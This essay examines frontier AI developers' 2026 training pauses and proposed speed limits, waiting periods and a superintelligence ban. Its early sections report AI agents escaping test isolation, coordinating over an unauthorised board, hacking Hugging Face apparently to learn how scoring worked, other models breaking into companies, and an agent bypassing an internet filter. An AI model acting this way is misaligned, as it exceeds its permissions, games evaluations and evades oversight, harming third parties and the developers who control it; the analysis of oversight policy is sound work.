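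This is the timing argument that Grace left open, that a developer that can delay for only a limited time should delay later models rather than earlier ones. The argument applies only to technical research. A six-month pause in 2023 might still have given legislators a head start on rules.

### The attack on Hugging Face

About 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. They came from an OpenAI test with about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's investigation that August found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, the attack used stolen credentials and a previously unknown weakness in Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced, on 21 July, that its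 own AI was responsible. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, while smaller runs continued. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so customers probably didn't wait long.

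Other companies had similar failures. According to KTVU, Anthropic announced on 30 July that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta's Muse got into another company's systems after a testing firm accidentally left it connected to the internet. Google disclosed in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

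### OpenAI's September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any other use of them that involved tools. The pause didn't cover less capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. The pause was to last until OpenAI was confident in its additional safeguards, so the company would decide when to end it.

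In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, say this pause came "at a real competitive cost" but give no figure.

News broke on 28 September that OpenAI had halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU attributes the decision to safety concerns among the company's researchers. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. The decision stopped a deployment, while development continued. OpenAI had planned the release for October and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the public waited perhaps a month longer for a new Astra model.

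### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that the delay would last at least six weeks, that it was mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic will extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

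Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 employees are moving to safety work. That transfer may matter more than the six weeks. In Gan's model, putting capability resources into safety during a pause did far more good than choosing the best time to pause.

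The company can keep selling its existing models and preparing the next training run. If its methods improve in the meantime, the model it starts training in January could be stronger than the one it would have started in November, which would recover part of the lost time.

Six weeks is also small compared with the recent acceleration. WPXI reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress had stopped for six weeks, the remaining 46 weeks of the year at double speed would produce as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed.

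### What rivals and investors did

Altman answered Amodei's first essay in September by agreeing that pacing was needed, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the whole plan and that the companies kept raising capital for more capable systems. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited his company's decision to delay a Muse model over safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026).

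Companies kept releasing new models. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), from the partisan site Freedom Bunker, counts four Gemini 4 models released by Google between mid-October and 18 November. ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic had also continued to release advanced models after the calls to slow down. A company can sincerely favour a common slowdown and still refuse to slow down alone, as the models of competition predict, so these releases don't prove that the companies' support was insincere.

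Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent to $106.45 on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI. The company had raised $81 billion on 19 November in the largest initial public offering on record. Its shares had been trading for less than two weeks, too short a time to know how much they normally move in a day, and other news may have moved them. The rise is weak evidence that markets reward caution, but it makes it harder to argue that shareholders always force a company to hurry.

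### Why these pauses don't show what a pause achieves

Each company changed several things at once. OpenAI paused training while it was also strengthening security, so either could explain a later drop in incidents. Part of any drop would also come simply from spending less time training. If a company trains for only nine weeks of a 13-week quarter, incidents during training should fall by about 31 percent even if each week of training is as dangerous as before.

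There is also no comparison group, because rivals had their own incidents and changed their practices in the same months, and all the companies followed what the others were doing. The costs are equally hard to estimate, because nobody knows when OpenAI would have released its models without the pauses. The pauses do show that a leading company can stop its most important training for a short time and remain a leading company. They do not show whether it could stop for a year, or whether the time made its next model safer.

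### Amodei's case for a slower pace

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind in September. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

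He proposed embedded evaluators at every frontier company, common safety standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, without halting training, and thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

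The follow-up, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with five elements:

- risk assessments for commercially released models
- mandatory testing by government agencies or testers they license
- embedded evaluators
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor without human involvement
- a block on training or deploying models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match

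The speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger new model to develop its successor (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, 2026). A qualified agency could extend the wait. During that time, people could study the new model, and researchers could still use it for safety work.

Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz supports both points but doubts the first two principles. He can't see how to specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game, and leading companies already test their models, so the value of a testing rule depends on what happens after a bad result.

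### How much a waiting period would slow development

A 60-day wait doesn't add 60 days to the development of the next model, because researchers keep working with the previous one. If nothing else changes, the delay for each new model is

delay = wait × (1 − speed of research with the old model ÷ speed with the new one)

For example, suppose the next model would take 90 days to develop with the new model's help, and research goes half as fast with the old one. During the 60-day wait, researchers do work that would have taken 30 days with the new model. They then need another 60 days, so the next model takes 120 days instead of 90. If the new model speeds up research by only 20 percent, the delay is 10 days. The rule therefore delays research most when each model is a large advance on the last, which is when an uncontrolled acceleration would be most dangerous. A company could weaken the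 rule by training models in smaller steps, unless the law also covered a series of small advances.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days, both far less than the year or two that Amodei had hoped for. A rough linear extrapolation from these two results suggests that a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months, which is between Amodei's proposal and the nine-month lag that the AI Futures Project gave as an example.

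The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day commitment is hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits would add up to 84 days, and by the formula above the real delay would be shorter still. Amodei calls the commitment a first small step. Its main use may be to show whether a company can follow such a rule at all.

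### OpenAI's capability thresholds

Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman published their own proposal, which would limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards. At the first, it would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. They argue that limits are needed because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if people couldn't understand it.

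OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity shows how well a language model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (the average probability the model gave to each next piece of text)

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the correct pieces of a text. A model that gives each correct piece a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. Perplexity also depends on how the text is divided. If two models each give a word a probability of 1/16, they predict it equally well. But a model that treats the word as one piece has a perplexity of 16, while a model that treats it as two pieces with probabilities of 1/4 each has a perplexity of 4. To compare perplexities, laboratories would need a common text that is in no one's training data and a common way to count pieces.

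Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. Perplexity also misses gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning, so a company could make a model much more capable without crossing a threshold set by perplexity alone. OpenAI is publishing its own figures, but they come from internal code that outsiders can't check. Even so, Amodei welcomed the metric as a step towards a common measure.

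The proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Altman called it a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI's earlier *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was more specific in one respect. It suggested limiting growth in frontier capability to a certain rate per year and creating an international authority, like the one for nuclear energy, that could inspect large AI projects. The new proposal gives governments no particular role.

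### A bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would permanently prohibit AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could destroy or disempower humanity. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill would first pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy ones not yet released, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. The head of the department would adjust the threshold each year.

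The pause could cause two problems. A ban on all modification would also stop a company from retraining a deployed model to fix a dangerous fault, so what Gan calls the state hazard would continue without one of its main remedies. The pause would also end only when officials finish their work. The 2025 suspension of gain-of-function funding had a similar condition, and officials missed their deadline by almost eleven months. Supporters of a long pause might welcome such a delay, but a law should be open about allowing it.

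| | Amodei | OpenAI | Sanders and Casar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit | Congress and an agency | Standards shared by laboratories | Congress and a new department |
| Enforcement | Power to block training or deployment | Not specified | Fines, loss of authorisation, up to 20 years in prison |
| Upper limit on capability | None | One that rises over time | Permanent ban on superintelligence |

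Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*), but it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Both versions remain in committee. Sanders plans to revive the bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Democrats will control both chambers by then, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. President Trump has rejected a slowdown, and without his signature the bill would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

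An American ban would not bind anyone abroad, so the bill also calls for international agreements to stop other countries from developing superintelligence (Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*). The bill does not create such an agreement, which would need other governments to accept both the ban and a way to check compliance.

### China

Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If every American company adopted a 60-day wait and Chinese developers didn't slow down, a delay of 126 days would use up about a third of a 12-month lead, or more than two thirds of a six-month one. A six-week delay at Anthropic alone shortens the American lead much less, because OpenAI and Google continue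 developing their models.

Amodei answers that the lead leaves room for reasonable precautions, and that export controls on chips can preserve it. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei believes, and doubts that China would push the frontier much further once it caught up. If Chinese companies rely heavily on learning from American models, slower American progress would slow them too. The objection is strongest against a long pause by one country and fairly weak against a wait of a few weeks.

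An agreement between the US and Chinese governments would remove much of the problem, but neither showed much interest in the one proposed. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump replied to the first essay that "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese side called the plan a "Cold War playbook". Amodei's support for export controls makes a deal harder to offer, since he is asking China to cooperate on safety while trying to keep it behind. He points to a new hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other as a first step.

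### Self-interest, antitrust law and the regulator's power

Some readers took the first essay for marketing ahead of Anthropic's public offering. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected to the second, arguing, according to Freedom Bunker, that leading companies with armies of lawyers would write the rules and then shut out competitors. The five principles differ in how much they favor large companies. A wait that applies only to models that advance the frontier holds back the leaders and doesn't affect a newcomer until it catches up. Mandatory audits and embedded evaluators have fixed costs, which large companies can pay more easily. A legislator worried about entrenchment could support the speed limit and ask for exemptions from the rest.

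Antitrust law creates another difficulty, because companies that agree to develop products more slowly may be restricting competition, whatever their reasons. Amodei acknowledges that some useful coordination is legally challenging and needs government support. A waiting period set by law avoids most of this problem because companies need no agreement with their rivals. OpenAI's shared standards carry more antitrust risk, especially if laboratories jointly limit how capable their products may become.

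Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. This is a serious objection to any rule that relies on judgement, and the AI Futures Project conceded a similar point about its own risk cap. A fixed 60-day wait gives an official little room to favour one company, but the power to extend the wait gives a lot. The Sanders and Casar bill would give officials much more power, since its department could license developers and order systems disconnected or disabled. Published criteria and quick appeals to the courts would reduce the danger of abuse but make it harder to act fast in an emergency.

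### Delays that outsiders can't check

A company that announces a delay might have missed the date anyway, because chips arrived late or an experiment failed. Outsiders, including rivals, have only Amodei's word that Anthropic would otherwise have begun pretraining in November. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of uncertainty makes mutual restraint harder to sustain.

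METR's team at Anthropic could check much of this from internal schedules and computing records, if it were asked to and could publish the answer. A waiting period is easier to check than a postponed start, because records show when researchers first used a new model for a given task. But safety work is exempt, so an evaluator would have to decide which experiments qualify.

Anthropic has also promised a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026)), the same month the postponed training run is due. If Anthropic publishes, before pretraining starts, the standard the new model must meet, outsiders will be able to judge whether the company met it.
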